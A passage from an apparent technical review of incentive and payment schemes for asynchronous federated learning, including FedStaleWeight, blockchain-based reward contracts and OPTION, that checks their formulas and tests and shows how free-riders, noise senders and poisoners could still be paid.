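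FedStaleWeight was tested on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten fast participants and five that were about seven times slower. The slow participants held all the images of four of the ten classes. FedStaleWeight reached a higher accuracy sooner than a buffer with equal weights, but the setting was close to the most favourable possible for it. The convergence proof is less convincing because it assumes that every participant is equally likely to appear in a buffer, which would make the reweighting unnecessary.

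Ma and colleagues assume continuous participation and leave dropouts to future work. Their rule would give C more weight than usual when it returned, even if its update was badly out of date. In their test set-up, a slow participant who shares a buffer with four fast ones would have more than 60 percent of the weight in that step. An attacker who reported as rarely would get the same share. FedBuff's discount would instead cut such an update to about a quarter of its weight.

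### Who bears the risk of a failed upload

With money at stake, a participant has to decide how much work to risk on an upload that may fail. Jiang and Wu (2021), in *A Reward Response Game in the Blockchain-powered Federated Learning System*, model this decision for a server that works in rounds. It announces a total reward and a deadline, and then shares the reward among the devices whose models arrive in time. If it pays by amount of data, a device expects to earn

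reward × chance of arriving in time × own data / (own data + data expected from others) − cost of training

Upload times follow a normal distribution. A device that trains longer claims a larger share but is more likely to miss the deadline, and it spends resources on training either way. C would earn nothing for a late model, however good it was, but could start the next round on equal terms.

Jiang and Wu conclude that uncertain upload times make devices train for longer. Their formula doesn't support this. In one test, the deadline is 140 time units and an upload takes 15 on average. For a reward of 100, they report that a device trains for 16 units if its upload time is fixed and 23 if it varies with a standard deviation of 1. But a device that stops after 16 units has 124 left to upload its model, so such a small variation should make no difference. For a reward of 800, the reported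 training time leaves 12 units for uploading, so about one model in 740 would arrive in time. A device that followed the formula would stop earlier, to leave time for a slow upload.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive mechanism design for semi-asynchronous blockchain-based federated edge learning*, build the risk into the price instead. Let c be the chance that an update misses its round, and s the fraction of the normal reward that a late update earns. Then

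expected pay = full pay × ((1 − c) + s·c·(1 − c))

If c is 30 percent and s is one half, a participant can expect 80.5 percent of full pay, so the server must set full pay at least 24 percent above the participant's costs or nobody will take part.

This insures participants against the average risk, but the model uses the same c for everyone. If C misses 60 percent of its rounds and the price allows for only 30 percent, C recovers about 65 percent of its costs. Setting a separate price for each participant would be fairer to C, but it would reward anyone who pretended to have a bad connection.

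Liu and colleagues set s to 10 in their simulations. Taken literally, this makes a late update worth ten on-time ones, so a participant who missed 30 percent of its rounds would earn 2.8 times as much as one who never missed any. They may have meant the number as a divisor, since they divide by staleness elsewhere in the paper.

### What a ledger can verify

Liu and colleagues run their scheme on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep and that nobody can alter unnoticed. Such a ledger is useful for enforcing payment. In Jiang and Wu's system, the server deposits the reward with a program on the blockchain. The program records when each model arrives, scores it on test data and pays out automatically, so the server cannot take the models and then refuse to pay.

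Enforcement has also become cheap. In *SettleFL*, Liang, Hua and colleagues (2026) report that settling the rewards for 50 training rounds cost about $4 on a test version of the Ethereum network. Their design takes contribution scores as given rather than measuring them, so the ledger would pay out rewards even if the scores were wrong.

*BCAFL* (2023) describes a blockchain scheme for asynchronous training. Participants take turns doing the server's job of combining models, and the ledger records each step.

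| Entry in the ledger | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash (digital fingerprint) of the model | Nobody has changed the model since | Whether it came from training |
| Digital signature | Which account sent the model | Whether one person holds several accounts |
| Training time, measured by trusted hardware | How long the participant took | What it did in that time |
| Other participants' test results | What the testers reported | Whether their data resemble the sender's |

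Other participants check each new model outside the ledger by testing it on their own data, and the model counts only once more than two thirds of all participants have returned results. The sender's credit depends on those results and on the accuracy and amount of data that the sender itself reports. C loses no credit directly for being late if its model still tests well, but a clinic with unusual patients will tend to get low marks from everyone else. If more than a third of the participants are offline, no model counts and nobody earns anything.

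A contract can run correctly and still pay a participant who cheats. In *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning*, Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues (2026) scored each update by its cosine similarity to the average of ten updates, including itself. As training settled, honest updates shrank while random noise kept its length, so the noise made up a growing share of the average. The cosine similarity between the noise and the average rose from 0.12 in round 2 to 0.50 in round 10.

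Two contracts were tested on handwritten digits. One paid in proportion to the public score. The other kept scores private, asked each participant for a cryptographic proof that its score was above a threshold, and paid everyone who passed the same amount. Cheats collected about 2.4 times as much under the private contract, and in the late rounds a participant who kept sending noise could take most of the reward. The proof was also not tied to the score that the server had calculated, so a participant could invent a score and prove that it passed.

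Scores that need more computation might catch more cheats, but *Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2026) points out that many computers on a blockchain have to repeat every calculation, which rules out heavy computation. In the paper's scheme, participants first record a hash of the place where their information is stored, and reveal the place later. A similar step could help C, because a hash is tiny and might get through a connection that drops a whole model. C could then prove that it had finished in time and deliver the update afterwards. The hash would show that a file existed, but not that it came from training.

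### OPTION: a fee for the download

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *OPTION*, put a price on the newest model, which free-riders can otherwise get by sending any report. Participants buy each download with credits, and they earn credits by uploading updates. The server sets new fees and rewards in every round, subject to three conditions:

- No loss from taking part: a selected participant's reward must cover its fee and its costs.
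- A fixed budget: over the whole training period, rewards may exceed fees by no more than a set amount.
- No cheap downloads: the fee must be at least the estimated cost of updating, which depends on how many versions the participant is behind.

The last condition relies on the law of one price, from economics. If downloading the model costs at least as much as keeping up by honest work, nobody can profit by skipping the work and downloading the model instead. The server cannot observe real costs, so it estimates them from the improvement in the model's test accuracy. After a long gap, C has missed more improvement than anyone else and will probably face the highest minimum fee. C may also have few credits, and the algorithm has no rule for a participant who runs out.

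As an invented example, suppose the fee is 3, the work costs 2 and the reward is 6. An honest participant gains 1 per round. If 30 percent of its uploads fail to arrive, its average reward drops to 4.2 and it loses 0.8 per round. It breaks even when one upload in six fails to arrive.

The server could raise the reward to about 7.1, which would cover a loss rate of 30 percent but would also more than double the gain of participants whose uploads always arrive. Refunding the fee for failed uploads would leave the honest participant with a gain of 0.1 per round. But the server cannot tell a lost upload from one that was never sent, so free-riders would claim the refund too.

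OPTION saves some interrupted work. A participant who could not send its gradient multiplies it by a decay factor and adds it to the next one. C would presumably earn one reward for both gradients, and OPTION does not correct the old one for how much the model has since changed.

### The running totals behind the prices

A participant may lose in one round and recover in a later one, so OPTION keeps a running total for each condition, which Pan and colleagues call a queue:

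- participant's shortfall = max(0, old shortfall − this round's gain)
- budget overrun = max(0, old overrun + rewards − fees − this round's share of the budget)
- arbitrage total = old total + the sum of |fee − minimum fee| over all participants

The server then looks for prices that improve the model without letting the totals grow. If C pays 3, does work that costs 2 and loses its upload, its shortfall rises by 5. If prices stayed the same, C would need five successful rounds to make up for that failure.

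The formula only adds to the arbitrage total, so the total can never shrink. It also counts a fee above the minimum as a violation, although the condition allows such fees. The last column below shows a total that counts only shortfalls and lets later fees offset them.

| Round | Fee | Minimum fee | Arbitrage total as printed | Total that can shrink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
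| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Pan and colleagues state a theorem that bounds all three totals together by a constant times a quantity that tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. An arbitrage total that starts above zero and never falls will eventually exceed this bound. They also report that this total fluctuated under rival schemes, which is impossible under the printed formula, so their tests probably measured something slightly different.

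Changing the formula would not be enough, because the minimum fee has to hold in every round. A running total allows a low fee in one round if a later fee makes up for it. This works for a budget, where only the final sum matters, but a free-rider can download in the cheap round and stay away in the expensive one.

The printed price formulas also treat unlucky participants badly. The fee is proportional to

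α × participant's shortfall − budget overrun

where α is a positive constant. Of two participants in the same round, the one who has lost more so far pays the higher fee. The reward does not make up for this, because the shortfall cancels out of its formula. If nobody has a shortfall and the budget is overrun, the fee turns negative and the server pays people to download. The formula for a participant's gain has the wrong sign as well, since it adds the cost of taking part instead of subtracting it. Some of these may be misprints, but anyone who builds OPTION from the paper will have to correct them first.

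### Who gets to download

OPTION's server also selects who may download in each round. A participant's chance is proportional to

exp(−versions behind − cost)

The first minus sign makes this rule favour participants with newer versions, although Pan and colleagues write that it favours those with older versions, to make selection fairer. If A is one version behind, C is eight behind and their costs are equal, A is about 1,100 times as likely to be selected. C falls further behind while it waits, which lowers its chances further. Without the first minus sign, the rule would match their description, and C would probably get the new model soon after reconnecting.

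Cost affects a participant's chance of being chosen just as much. A participant whose cost is ten units higher is 22,000 times less likely to be chosen, and costs in the tests varied enough to make such differences common. The chances of all participants add up to 1, so if the server follows the printed rule, it sends the model to only one participant per round on average.

### What the tests of OPTION measured

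Pan and colleagues tested OPTION with 80 participants and a budget of 40,000, or 200 per round. They compared it with FRAD, which detects free-riders in synchronous training, and with two payment schemes, ANALYTICS and OIMAF. They call OIMAF the only existing incentive scheme for asynchronous training, but they overlook the contracts of Yang and colleagues.

OPTION reportedly increased the number of valid updates by at least 23.97 percent. The figure comes from counting "offline" devices, meaning those that did not upload. The server did not check whether updates were genuine. The underlying model assumes that participants are more likely to upload when they gain more by doing so, and the paper describes no test in which participants sent fake updates. The result therefore suggests that OPTION's prices make more participants willing to contribute, but it is weak evidence about free-riders.

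The accuracy figures cover both the server's model and the average of the participants' copies, some of which are out of date. The table compares OPTION with the best of the three rival schemes in each case, in percent.

| Dataset | Server's model, OPTION | Server's model, best rival | Participants' copies, OPTION | Participants' copies, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 93.8 | 92.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 |
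| CIFAR-10 | 85.3 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 73.3 |
| CINIC-10 | 41.0 | 36.9 | 32.9 | 29.3 |

The improvement in accuracy is "at least" 3.01 percent in the paper's abstract but "up to" 3.01 percent in its introduction. The results support the abstract. On the digits, the participants' copies of the model were 2.7 percentage points more accurate than under the best competing method, a relative gain of 3.01 percent. The relative gains on the other two datasets were 11 and 12 percent. These averages don't show how participants with bad connections fared, because a few very old copies could have little effect on an average of 80.

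### Would a cheat be paid?

The abstract of *OPTION* describes credits as coming from "verified contributions". The algorithm sets fees, selects participants, sends out the model and calculates rewards, but has no step that tests uploads. The reward formula depends on costs, version gaps, the state of the model and the running totals, but not on the content of the participant's update.

The next table again uses the fee of 3, the work cost of 2 and the reward of 6. A participant who forecasts the next update, as in the ACE attack, has almost no costs apart from the fee.

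| Participant | Gain per round if every upload arrives | Gain if 30 percent are lost |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | −0.8 |
| Downloads and sends nothing | −3 | −3 |
| Sends a forecast or random numbers | 3 | 1.2 |

The download fee stops free-riders who send nothing, but one who sends a fake update earns three times as much as an honest participant, and still profits on a connection where an honest participant loses money. A poisoner would also collect the reward, minus what it spent preparing the attack.

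OPTION's server could test each update on its own data and pay only for those that improve the model. Crude poisoning and random noise would then usually earn nothing. A good forecast would still earn the reward because it improves the model, and so would an otherwise useful update with a hidden backdoor.

The other schemes have similar gaps. The score used by Yang and colleagues includes the participant's training loss, which only the participant can measure, so a dishonest participant could report a falsely low loss to gain pay and influence. The 30 attackers in their experiments altered labels and apparently did not misreport their losses. Jiang and Wu acknowledge that devices may exaggerate their contributions and rely on the blockchain program's test data to prevent it, which exposes their scheme to the same forecasts and backdoors. FedStaleWeight does not check updates.

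Higher rewards meant for honest participants with bad connections also go to cheats who send fake updates. At a reward of 7.1, C would roughly break even even though it loses 30 percent of its uploads, but a forecaster with an equally bad connection would gain 2 per round.
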